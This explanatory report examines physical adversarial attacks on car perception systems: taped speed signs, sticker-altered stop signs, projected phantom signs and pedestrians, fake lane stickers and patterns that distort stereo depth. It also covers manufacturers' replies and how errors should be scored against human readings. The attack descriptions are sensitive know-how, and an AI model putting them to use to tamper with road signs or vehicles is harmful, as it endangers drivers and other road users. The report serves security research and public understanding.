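# When an Attack That Fools a Machine Would Also Fool a Careful Person: Judging Failures of Perception Systems

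## The altered speed sign and the terms needed to discuss it

Many cars have a camera that reads road signs and shows the driver the speed limit, and in some models the cruise control can take its target speed from the same reading. The camera and its software form a perception system, the part of a machine that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "speed limit 35". Since at least 2017, researchers have altered signs to find out when these systems fail. When a system misreads an altered sign, its manufacturer can answer that a person would have misread it too. That answer raises a question of fact, whether a careful person would misread the sign, and a question of responsibility, whether the mistake would then still count against the machine.

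In February 2020, the security company McAfee published a test on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, describes a strip of black electrical tape about two inches long that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. (ADAS stands for "advanced driver assistance systems.") The cars read signs through a camera built around Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. With the tape in place, the camera read 85 mph, and if the driver then switched on cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards that speed.

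### From the laboratory to the car

The researchers started by repeating published attacks on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Their first target was their own classifier, which read stop signs through a webcam. They found small changes to photographs of a sign that made the classifier misread it, then used stickers to reproduce those changes on a real sign. A change made to an input, whether in pixels or on an object, is called a perturbation. With the right colours, sizes and positions, the stickers made the classifier report an "Added Lane" sign instead of a stop sign. Placing stickers at random or covering part of the sign did not fool it, so clutter alone does not explain the result.

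McAfee then switched to speed limit signs, because cars of the time did not brake automatically for stop signs, but some passed speed limits to other functions. In the published laboratory examples, the classifier labeled the altered 35 sign as 45. One of these attacks also worked on three well-known image-recognition networks that the team had not built.

The researchers could not see how the Mobileye camera's software worked. Security researchers call such a system a black box, and one whose workings the attacker knows a white box. McAfee hypothesized that an attack developed on a white box would carry over to a black box if both relied on similar features of the image. Four stickers on a 35 mph sign fooled the Teslas almost immediately, and the camera read 85. The team then removed stickers to find when the misreading would stop, but it persisted even with only the single strip of tape.

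That reduction matters for the dispute that followed, because a single bar across the middle of a 3 is much closer to ordinary defacement than the first stickers were. Those came out of work on a laboratory classifier, and McAfee itself called them easily noticeable. A 3 differs from an 8 by two gaps on its left side, and a longer middle bar narrows both without closing either. The car also read the sign as 85, whereas the laboratory examples had been classified as 45. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Mobileye camera was reacting to the likeness between a 3 and an 8 and not to a quirk it shared with the laboratory classifier.

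Until then, the wrong number had appeared only on the driver's display. The researchers learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes that a driver could set the cruise control to the speed limit determined by a feature called Speed Assist. They tried this in a Tesla with both features that belonged to a colleague, Mark Bereza. *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) describes the video. The car rolls slowly along, a small "85" appears on the instrument cluster, and when the driver activates the cruise control, the car immediately tries to reach 85.

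McAfee reports that the effect seemed possible only on the first implementation of the cruise control, when the driver engaged it by double-tapping the lever. The researchers could not explain why the order of actions mattered. FenderBender's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020) quotes an email to Vox in which Povolny attributed this to the proprietary software.

The video shows a car heading for 85 mph, but the tester braked for safety well before it reached that speed. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* puts the car's speed when the tester braked at about 50 mph. MIT Technology Review makes a different claim, that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour", a figure that matches the gap between 35 and 85 mph.

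The camera also misread the sign less consistently than the video suggests. The Register reports 125 runs with a Model X over four days, using several styles of alteration. The tape strip was used in 43 of those runs, and the camera read 85 in 25 of the 43, or 58%. If the runs were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would be about 43% to 72%, but repeated runs with one car over a few days are probably not independent. A McAfee spokesperson said that whenever the camera misread the sign, the cruise control set the wrong target speed. These counts may not be for the car in the video, because McAfee's caption, reproduced in *Hackers Modify Speed Limit Sign To Trick Tesla First-Gen Autopilot* (Loveday, 2020), names a Model S.

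McAfee also tried the attack on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. It did not appear to work, though McAfee called this testing "very limited". Newer Teslas did not use Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed signs at all. The result therefore applies to one generation of hardware. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable to this exact attack and found no sign that anyone had tried it on the other makes that used the same chip.

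### What Mobileye, Tesla and McAfee said

Autocar Professional's *McAfee study raises the red flag on increasing threat of AI security* (2020) quotes Mobileye's reply. The altered signs "can confuse a human eye", the company wrote, and "therefore we do not consider this an adversarial attack". It also said that regulators determine the fonts on traffic signs, so developers of driver assistance concentrate on harder problems, and that it had designed this system to support human drivers. It added that autonomous vehicles will not rely on sensing alone, because other data, such as maps compiled from many vehicles, will back up the camera.

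The point about human drivers depends on the difference between driver assistance and automated driving, which the news coverage often blurred. Driver assistance helps a driver who remains responsible for watching the road, while an automated driving system does all the driving itself, at least under stated conditions. Tesla's cruise control was driver assistance, even though McAfee wrote that the car sped up "autonomously". The driver had to engage it, could see both the sign and the "85" on the display, and could brake.

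McAfee largely agreed with Mobileye about the practical danger. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reports the company's view that the flaw posed no serious risk to motorists. Povolny thought it "quite improbable" that attackers would use it before fully autonomous vehicles arrived. The researchers also told The Register that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake, and that collision avoidance might help prevent a crash. Stumpf adds that the cruise control's main input was the car in front, so the tape could not send a Tesla into stopped traffic.

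Povolny argued, according to MIT Technology Review, that machines will take over tasks that people now do, and that researchers should find the machines' weaknesses before that happens. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told Beene that the danger is that an attacker can succeed with little access, just by changing the physical surroundings. She wanted autonomous cars to pass a "vision test". Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, criticised the existing product. He told CBS News, in *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, that the study showed the dangers of relying too heavily on such technology without regulation or supervision.

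Tesla said little in public and did not reply to Beene or Autocar Professional. McAfee had disclosed the findings to Tesla on 27 September 2019 and to Mobileye on 3 October. Both companies expressed interest and thanks, but neither announced a plan to change the cameras already on the road, although Mobileye said its more recent versions dealt with the problem. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the issue in that generation of hardware.

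### The claim about the human eye

Nobody in the exchange tested Mobileye's claim about people. In the company's written statement, to "confuse" an eye might mean only that a person hesitates, or notices something odd about the digit, and still reads 35. CBS News and MIT Technology Review both paraphrased the company as saying that the sign could make a person read 85, which is a stronger claim and a more useful one if true. Mobileye's statement also did not distinguish the four stickers from the single strip of tape. Gizmodo noticed this and suggested that the claim might hold for the stickers but not for the tape.

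According to Stumpf, the researchers looked for alterations that would leave a person able to recognise the sign easily as 35. Showing that they succeeded would require evidence about actual readers. The closest thing in McAfee's account is the remark that many people who saw the taped sign "didn't realize the sign had been altered at all". The post doesn't include the number of viewers or the speed they read. Those who overlooked the tape could have read an ordinary 35, in which case only the machine was wrong, or they could have taken the altered digit for an ordinary 8.

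Journalists who looked at the photographs were mostly confident that people would read the sign correctly. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* says no sober, sighted person would be fooled, and Loveday thinks a human would likely still see 35. Both writers knew the right answer in advance and could study a photograph at leisure, which is much easier than reading a sign from a moving car.

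### When an altered sign is an adversarial example

Mobileye's conclusion that the taped sign is not an adversarial example depends on how the term is defined. McAfee's *Introduction and Application of Model Hacking* uses it to mean an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model go wrong. The taped sign meets this definition whether or not people would misread it, so Mobileye's conclusion does not follow from its premise. It would follow from a narrower definition that requires people to read the input correctly, and researchers do disagree about what counts as a wrong answer. This report uses the term in the broad sense, so an adversarial example need not be invisible to people or harmless to them.

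The attack was also a physical attack, meaning that it changed the sign itself and not the data inside the car. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking*, a paper from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, describes the classic idea of hacking as unauthorised access to a protected system and contrasts it with techniques that manipulate a machine learning model without breaking into the computer. Taping a road sign belongs with these techniques because it requires no password and no contact with the vehicle.

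The definition depends on intention, so it leaves out much of the practical problem. Jalopnik points out that rust, wear or stray debris could alter a sign the way an attacker would. A dark streak of rust in the same place might produce the same reading of 85, but it would not be an adversarial example because nobody designed it. This possibility also weakens Mobileye's argument about fonts, because regulators have much less control over how a sign looks after years by the roadside than over how it looks when new.

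### Four ways a reading can turn out

Comparing the machine's reading with the human reading makes the dispute easier to handle. The human standard is the careful observer, a person with normal sight who pays attention to the sign and has as long to read it as a driver would. This excludes a driver who was looking at a phone, whose mistake is not evidence about the sign, and a journalist with a photograph, who has more time than a driver. For now, the correct answer is 35, the number the road authority put on the sign.

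| | Careful observers read the sign correctly | Careful observers misread the sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine reads the sign correctly** | No misreading | Human-only misreading |
| **Machine misreads the sign** | Machine-only misreading | Shared misreading |

The upper right cell, where the machine is right and careful observers are wrong, is plausible. A car that checked its camera against a map with the proper limit could get 35 even if every person on the road read the sign as 85, and Beene notes that manufacturers were already adding such maps in 2020. The researchers were looking for a misreading that only the machine would make. On the stronger reading of Mobileye's reply, the taped sign belongs in the last cell, where the machine and careful observers are both wrong.

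A single sign will rarely fit in one cell, because both the camera's readings and people's readings vary. The camera misread the tape in 58% of the recorded runs. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of careful observers also read 85. If the two kinds of error were independent and each run were paired with a random observer, both would misread the sign in about 6 cases out of 100, and only the camera would misread it in about 52. The claim "a person would have misread it too" would then be true of some people but would apply to only a tenth of the camera's errors. If 90% of observers read 85, it would apply to nearly all of them. Nobody in the 2020 exchange reported what share of people misread the sign.

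If that figure turned out to be close to zero, Mobileye's first argument would be factually wrong, and the company would have to rely on its points about driver assistance and maps. If the figure were high, the harder disagreement would remain. Mobileye can say that a camera has done its job if it reads a sign as careful people do, since authorities put up signs for people to read. A critic can answer that the limit on that road is still 35, that a vehicle can consult more than one sign, and that, as Jalopnik argues, nearly all drivers who saw even a genuine 85 mph sign on a busy city street would at least suspect a mistake. The dispute is over whether a perception system has failed when both it and careful observers read 85, and whether the observers' error excuses what the car does next.

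## What was altered, what was tested and how manufacturers replied

McAfee's strip of tape is one of many alterations that researchers have tried on cars or on the kind of software that cars use. Some researchers attacked a program they had trained themselves, while others drove a car that anyone could buy, so their success rates are barely comparable. Manufacturers' replies differ too, and a reply that addresses one experiment may be irrelevant to another.

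Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks on vehicle cameras by what the attacker targets (the training data, the model or the input), what the attacker must be able to do, and how exposed vehicles are in practice. Once a manufacturer says that a person would have been fooled as well, a reader also needs to know about people. Four questions cover most of this:

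- What did the researchers change, and what would an attacker need in order to do the same?
- Did they test a model, a product on sale, or a product in a moving car?
- What did people see, and did anyone measure it?
- What did the manufacturer say, and about which product?

As with the strip of tape, whether people notice an alteration is a separate question from whether they misread the sign. Whether they believe the sign is a third question, since a driver can read a projected "90" correctly and know that no road authority put it there. A researcher may have evidence on one of these questions and none on the others.

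### From a laboratory classifier to a car on sale

The best-known altered stop sign comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real sign and tried to make a classifier report a 45 mph speed limit. They had built the classifier themselves to sort pictures of American signs into 17 kinds, and it was right on 91% of its test images.

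The team first photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed it with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph. To separate the effect of the stickers from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, they counted only views in which the classifier read the clean sign correctly. The success rate was the share of these views in which it read the altered sign as the attacker's chosen answer. This rate doesn't depend on how people read the sign, so an attack that also fooled every driver would score just as highly.

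With the best set of stickers, the classifier labeled the stop sign Speed Limit 45 in all 15 still views and in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. A second set, made to look like graffiti, worked in only 10 of the 15 still views. Even with the best stickers, the margin was sometimes narrow, as in one view where the classifier gave 37% confidence to Speed Limit 45 and 31% to Stop. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, labeled a similarly altered stop sign Speed Limit 80 in 80% of still views and 87.5% of frames.

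These figures depend on the researchers having cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame, a step that no car on the road would have. When a program chose the crop semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the attack's average success at producing the chosen answer fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the other. The classifiers still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which would matter just as much to a driver. A car also needs a detector, a program that finds the sign in the scene before a classifier can identify it, and Eykholt and colleagues left detectors to later work.

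The researchers designed the stickers to look like ordinary vandalism, which they expected drivers to ignore, but they did not test this. In an online FAQ quoted by UC San Diego, the team said casual observers would be unlikely to suspect anything and acknowledged that real self-driving cars may not be vulnerable. Their claims about people concern whether drivers would notice the tampering, not whether they would misread the sign. It is hard to imagine many drivers mistaking a red octagon marked STOP for a speed limit sign, so this is very probably a misreading only a machine would make, but that judgment rests on common sense, not measurement. No manufacturer had to reply, because the team had not attacked anyone's product.

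*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled the sign reader of a commercial car in real driving. The researchers claimed this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. They had no access to the car's software, and they designed the changes so that people would be less likely to notice them. That is again a design aim, and meeting it would show only that the changes were hard to notice.

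An attack that works on one car may not work on others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial sign readers. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, but the overall success rate was much lower than the researchers had expected from academic results. They suggest that one reason may be a common design feature they call spatial memorization, in which the system remembers a sign and its position once it has detected it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign then gains little by fooling the camera in later frames. This evidence favours the manufacturers, and it comes from outside researchers who tested whole products.

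### Signs made of light

Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, left the real signs alone and added false ones. In *MobilBye*, they used a drone with a projector to show a false speed limit to a Renault Captur as it drove through a built-up area. The car carried a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that alerts the driver through a small display but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The limit on the road was 30 km/h, but the display changed to 90.

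The team also tested what the device would accept as a sign. It ignored speed limits in seven wrong shapes, including a triangle and a star, but accepted signs in the wrong colours. It changed some limits that no authority uses into familiar ones, displaying a projected 69 as 60 and a projected 180 as 110. A projection lasting a tenth of a second could fool it. The researchers did not test any human readers.

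Anyone who saw the projection would read "90", just as the device did, so neither would be mistaken about the number shown. But the device was wrong about the road's speed limit, and most people would probably have been right because they would have recognised a projection. The table entry therefore depends on whether the question is about the number or the speed limit, and manufacturers and critics can each choose the question that suits them.

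In a conference call described in Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, senior Mobileye executives denied that the demonstration was spoofing, a word they reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. They saw no vulnerability or flaw, because the camera had seen a picture of a street sign and accepted it. They added that this level of image recognition would also be good enough for semi-autonomous vehicles, where other inputs such as GPS would contradict a false sign. The reporter answered that the camera had accepted a sign "that no human driver ever would", though he granted that a device that only informs the driver could do little harm.

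This definition is hard to reconcile with Mobileye's reply to McAfee. The company discounted the input in the drone case because people would recognise it as an attack, and the tape because it could confuse people. Under both rules, only alterations that people read correctly and do not recognise as an attack would count. Eykholt and colleagues hoped their graffiti-like stickers would meet both conditions, and the strip of tape may too, if the people who overlooked it read the sign as 35. But the executives were discussing "spoofing" and the later statement was about an "adversarial attack", so Mobileye may never have meant the two as one rule.

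The Ben-Gurion group then tested Teslas in *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues. They call an image without depth a phantom if it causes a driver assistance system to react as if to a real object. At night, a Tesla Model X stopped for a projected pedestrian. A later version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, stopped the car for a stop sign that the researchers had inserted into a video on a roadside screen. They used a television-sized screen on a small road, so the effect of a full-size highway billboard is an extrapolation.

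The sources disagree about how long a phantom image had to appear to fool the Tesla. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by the university's cyber security group, Cyber@BGU, gives 0.42 seconds as the time that reliably fooled the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye device. The summary on the researchers' page gives 0.125 seconds for the Tesla. The shorter time may have worked occasionally and the longer one reliably, but neither source confirms this.

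Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told WIRED that "the driver won't even notice at all". The team wrote an algorithm to find the parts of a video that would draw the eye least, but it predicts human attention and doesn't count how many drivers missed the sign. If Mirsky is right, a driver who overlooks the phantom still has the correct belief about the road, and only the machine is wrong. But a driver looking straight at the screen might see a flash of red and brake too.

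Neither company answered WIRED, but Tesla had written to the researchers that Autopilot is "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver" whose hands are on the wheel. Mirsky replied that people do not use it that way.

### Markings on the road

In 2019 the Chinese team Tencent Keen Security Lab tested lane markings rather than signs. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* covers several experiments on a Tesla. The South China Morning Post noted that the lab's parent company, Tencent, was a Tesla shareholder.

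The team first tried to make a lane line disappear. When they changed the camera image only slightly, the software detected the line almost as well as before. Patches on a real road did remove the line from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and covered lines. The weaker alterations therefore belong in the "no misreading" cell.

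The team then did the opposite and added a false lane line. With Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, switched on, the car took small stickers on the road for the edge of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. According to the team, the car based its decision only on the lines its cameras found, and could have avoided the error if it had recognised that the false lane led into opposing traffic. They called the stickers inconspicuous, but they judged this by eye and knew where to look. A careful observer would presumably have seen no lane, only some marks on the asphalt or nothing at all.

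Tencent's researchers also made the automatic windscreen wipers start on a dry car by showing the camera an image on a television. In another test, they fed an altered picture directly into the car's computer and raised its rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although they could hardly tell the picture from the original. Because this test bypassed the camera, it is strong evidence about the neural network but weak evidence about what someone at the roadside could do.

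Tencent Keen Security Lab's announcement, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), prints Tesla's replies in full. On the wipers, Tesla objected that a television directly in front of the windscreen is "not a real-world situation that drivers would face". Its reply on the lane stickers also used the phrase "not a real-world concern", but on the grounds that the driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to do so. Although the phrase sounds like a claim that nobody would try the attack, Tesla's argument is about who is in charge of the car.

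The lab had also broken into the car's software and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported the work. The company thus patched a flaw in its software but treated altered surroundings as the driver's concern. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the research "solid work". InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes a statement in which Tesla praised the team's skill but said the report did not qualify for a reward under its bug bounty programme.

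### Hidden obstacles and false distances

In few of these cases does the manufacturer have much hope of showing that people would make the same error, but it has a better chance when a picture conceals an obstacle. In March 2025 Mark Rober, an American engineer who makes science videos for YouTube, drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot towards a wall bearing a picture of the road behind it. The car went through the wall. A second car, which used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, stopped in front of it. Viewers argued about whether Rober should have used Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, and about whether an attentive driver would have seen the wall. Rober could not answer the question about drivers by driving the car himself, because he knew the wall was there. A useful test would have to record where drivers who did not expect the wall began to brake.

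Research on stereo cameras raises the same possibility. A stereo system uses two cameras a short distance apart and finds the same point in both pictures. The point's shift between the pictures, called the disparity, gives its distance:

distance = (focal length × separation of the cameras) / disparity

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a car 30 metres ahead produces a disparity of 10 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points and measures a disparity of 15 pixels, it will place the car at 20 metres.

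Repeated patterns make this mistake more likely, because one stripe looks much like the next. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announces work by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. They found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When they projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team tested its defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed facility. The release gives no error sizes or success rates, names no manufacturer and mentions no test of people.

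A manufacturer could still try the argument about human error here. People sometimes match the wrong parts of a repeating wallpaper pattern and see it at the wrong depth. But a driver can also judge the distance to a car from its size and its position on the road, so a lapse in stereo vision need not produce a wrong judgement. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that blends an object into its background and makes stereo models misjudge depth. A driver might also miss an object that blends in well enough, which would make this a candidate for the "shared misreading" cell. The reported success is against models, and the effect on drivers would need a separate experiment.

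### Four kinds of reply

The manufacturers' answers in these cases, together with Mobileye's to McAfee, come down to four arguments.

| Reply | Who has used it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A person would be fooled too | Mobileye | The share of careful observers who misread the same altered object under driving conditions |
| The product only assists a driver | Tesla, Mobileye | Records of how often, and how quickly, ordinary users correct the error |
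| Maps or other sensors will catch it | Mobileye, an engineer at Cruise | The same attack repeated on the complete system |
| Nobody would do it | Tesla | Incident records from a company able to recognise such an attack |

Mobileye's statement about the taped sign is the only clear case here of a manufacturer arguing that a person would be fooled too, and the company gave no count of people who misread the sign. Tesla did not use this argument against the Tencent or Ben-Gurion researchers. It would have fit poorly, since a driver who sees stickers on the asphalt doesn't take them for a lane. It is harder to tell whether manufacturers still rely on the argument in 2026, because the University of Florida quotes no company and the makers of the affected systems had no public accusation to answer.

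The researchers have not done much better. Eykholt and colleagues, Tencent's team and the Ben-Gurion group all made claims about what a person would notice, but they relied on their own eyes or on a prediction. A manufacturer that ran even a small reading test would have better evidence on this point than they do.

The reply that the product only assists a driver is strongest for the Mobileye 630 PRO. Its specification shows that it has no control over the car, so a false "90" does harm only if the driver believes it. For Autopilot, which steers and brakes, the strength of the reply depends on how drivers behave. Tesla's statements describe what drivers should do but give no figures on what they do. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* contrasts these statements with two events. Police in California had arrested a Tesla driver who had allegedly fallen asleep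 while drunk, and American accident investigators had partly blamed a fatal Model S crash on insufficient system controls. Two events do not establish a rate, but they show that drivers cannot be assumed to be ready to take over.

The reply is also more convincing for steering than for braking. A driver can pull the wheel back while the car drifts towards the wrong lane, but sudden braking may be over before the driver understands it. Rampazzi points out that the danger then falls on the vehicles behind, whose drivers never agreed to supervise the system.

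**Maps or other sensors will catch it.** Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at Cruise, a self-driving company that General Motors owned, told WIRED he expected most truly autonomous cars to be immune to phantoms, because lidar measures distance and an image on a billboard has no depth. This argument holds for a projected pedestrian but is much weaker for a taped speed sign, which is a real board of the right shape in the right place. Miller offered no test results, and the Ben-Gurion group had not tried its attacks on cars with lidar.

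Ben Nassi, a member of that group, believed that Tesla relied on the camera whenever it showed an obstacle, even if the other sensors found nothing. He said a car that ignored everything its other sensors failed to confirm would probably have some accidents. Instead of cross-checking sensors, his group used software that examined the light, context, surface and depth of each object the camera detected. In their tests it caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting a real object. If that result holds outside their tests, camera images contain enough information to distinguish phantoms from real objects, which weakens Mobileye's position that an image of a sign is good enough to accept.

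One reply was that nobody would carry out such an attack, which is a claim about the threat model, meaning what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It was fair as a description of Tencent's television. Tesla also said that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. This is some evidence, but its weight depends on how the company looked. A driver whose car brakes for a half-second image would have nothing to photograph afterwards and might report an unexplained stop, and Tesla did not say how it would tell such a report from any other. As Rampazzi stressed, stripes on a fence can also upset a depth estimate when no attacker is involved, and doubts about an attacker's motives do not address that case.

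## Fixing the correct answer the system is judged against

Anyone who calls a camera's reading of "85" on a speed limit sign a mistake has already decided that the right answer was 35. The answer used to score a system is the reference answer, which machine learning researchers usually call the ground truth or the label. On most roads nobody has to choose one, because the number on the sign, the number people read and the legal limit are the same. Altering the sign can make these differ, and whether the camera was wrong then depends on which one the judge uses.

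### Four reference answers and three signs

Four things could plausibly count as the correct answer. The original label is the number on the sign before anyone altered it. The human reading is what a careful observer reads on the sign now. The legal limit is the speed the road authority has set for that stretch of road. The safe action is how a vehicle ought to drive there, rather than a number.

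Suppose a road with a legal limit of 35 mph has three altered signs. The first has a strip of tape on it, but people still read 35. On the second, a sticker covers the 3, leaving only the 5. Someone has replaced the third with a well-made sign that reads 85. In each case, the camera reports 85 and the cruise control takes that as its target speed.

| Sign | Original label | Human reading | Legal limit | Safe action |
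|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape, people still read 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | Stay near 35 |
| First digit covered | 35 | No number | 35 | Do not speed up without a readable limit |
| Board replaced by an "85" | 35 | 85 | 35 | Do not speed up to 85 |

The camera is wrong about the taped sign in every column, so the manufacturer could argue only about responsibility. That row is based on the assumption that people read McAfee's sign as 35, which nobody has measured.

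A report of 85 for the covered sign is also wrong in every column. A report of 35 is correct by the original label and the legal limit, but not by the human reading, since nobody could make out a 3 from what is left on the board. The camera has either guessed or used something other than the sign, such as a map. A test scored by the original label would count a lucky guess as correct and a report that the sign is unreadable as an error, though the second is arguably the better behaviour.

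With the replacement board, the camera is wrong by the original label, the legal limit and the safe action, and right only by the human reading. The manufacturer has a good case for using the human reading here, because a sign reader has only the sign to work with, and no image of a well-made 85 shows that the limit is 35. The critic objects that this lets the attacker set the correct answer, since being fooled by a clumsy alteration that people see through would count against the camera, but being fooled by a perfect forgery would not.

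As with the drone's projected 90, one side is judging whether the system read the number shown, and the other whether it got the speed limit right. A driver who glances at the dashboard takes the number there as the limit. The human reading is therefore a fair reference for a component that transcribes signs, but a product that tells drivers how fast they may go or sets the car's speed is better judged against the legal limit. A manufacturer that sells the whole product can't defend it by showing that the transcription was accurate.

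The legal limit also has a weakness as the correct answer, because it can differ from the limit on the sign. If the authority lowers the limit to 25 in the morning but doesn't change the sign until the afternoon, a camera that reads the sign perfectly is wrong until then, with no attacker involved. A camera alone cannot meet this standard, so using it amounts to testing the camera together with a map.

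The original label is easy to use, because the tester knows it in advance and doesn't need human readers. But a projected sign like the Ben-Gurion group's has no original label, because there was no board. The original label also gives the wrong result when a road crew covers a 35 with a temporary 25. To exclude that case, the tester has to ask who was entitled to change the sign, so the correct answer depends on the road authority again.

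### What counts as a mistake

The research literature has not settled which reference answer to use, because its best-known definition of adversarial examples does not specify who decides what a mistake is. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) quotes Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who define adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". McAfee used the same broad definition.

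Most experiments use a narrower definition. In the notation of Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the image x if

D(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Here D measures the distance between the two images, ε is the largest distance allowed, f is the model and y is the true label of x. The definition uses the original label on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows. If that assumption holds, people would give the changed image the same label, so there is no need to ask them. Otherwise, the model's answer is still marked right or wrong against the original label, and the result may be one that no human viewer would accept.

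Whether a change is small depends on how one measures it. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, and another is the number of pixels changed. A strip of black tape on a white board alters few pixels but changes them almost as much as possible, so it is large by the first measure and small by the second. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem with two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph. One has a pineapple in place of the bird, and the other has added random noise that nobody would notice. By a third common measure, which combines the changes to all pixels, the two alterations are the same size.

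They also prove that an ideal distance measure would be as hard to build as a solution to the recognition task itself. Such a measure would always place pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things, so a program could label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest known one.

Elsayed and colleagues reject defining a mistake as any answer that differs from people's, because people could then never be mistaken, and adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition. They set out to make such examples, and their altered pictures did sway people who saw each one only briefly. They point out that whether a number is prime has an objectively correct answer, and that we want a model to give that answer rather than a hurried person's. They admit that pictures are harder, since an altered photograph may no longer show any real scene. In their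 experiment, they used each picture's original label as the correct answer, assuming that their changes were too small to alter the true class.

The argument defeats a definition that judges each person by their own answer. It is weaker against a standard set by careful observers, because someone who glimpses a sign for a fraction of a second can be wrong by the standard of people who had time to read it. Elsayed and colleagues used a similar idea when they kept their changes small enough that a person with no time limit would still see the original class. The human reading can therefore still serve as the reference answer if the judge states which people count and how long they may look.

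The comparison with prime numbers also fits a road's speed limit better than it fits the digits on the sign. The limit doesn't depend on how people read the sign, but whether a painted shape is a 3 or an 8 does, because digits are conventions. If every careful reader takes a shape for an 8, there is a strong case that it is one.

The choice of reference answer affects how to judge Mobileye's reply that the altered signs "can confuse a human eye". If the human reading is the reference answer, a person who reads 85 is not confused and the camera is right. People can misread the sign as 85 only if the reference answer is something other than the human reading, and is still 35. In that case the camera is also wrong, and the company is offering human error as an excuse. To show that the camera was right, a manufacturer needs evidence that careful observers read 85. To excuse a wrong reading, it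 needs that evidence and also a reason why a machine may make the errors that people make.

### Two error rates that cannot both be zero

Researchers measure robustness by letting an attacker choose the worst permitted change to each test image and counting how often the model then fails. Tramèr and colleagues give the standard formula, which in words and symbols is

original-label error = E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ]

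Δ is the change to the image and ‖Δ‖ is its size. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, one successful change is enough to count the image as a failure, and E averages over the test images. If an attacker can find a successful change for 30 images out of 100, the error is 30% and the robust accuracy is 70%.

The version based on people replaces the fixed label y with O(x + Δ), the class that people give to the altered image:

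human-reading error = E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ O(x + Δ)} ]

People may also find an image unreadable, in which case Tramèr and colleagues let O return "no class". The maximum then covers only changes after which O still assigns the image a class.

No model can bring both errors to zero once a permitted change alters what people see. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose that for some image x with label y, a change Δ within the limit makes people read x + Δ as y′, where y′ ≠ y.
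2. Zero original-label error requires f(x + Δ) = y, zero human-reading error requires f(x + Δ) = y′, and f gives only one answer.

It also follows that the two errors add up to at least p, the share of test images that have such a change within the limit, because each of these images counts as a failure in one formula or the other. If p = 10%, a model with an original-label error of 2% must have a human-reading error of at least 8%. An engineer who keeps tuning the system to lower one error will eventually raise the other.

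The two formulas do not conflict when the sign is covered. People see no number, so the human-reading formula excludes the image, and a model that keeps reporting 35 satisfies both. The formulas do conflict when the sign is convincingly altered to read 85, but only if the limit ε is large enough to allow such a big change.

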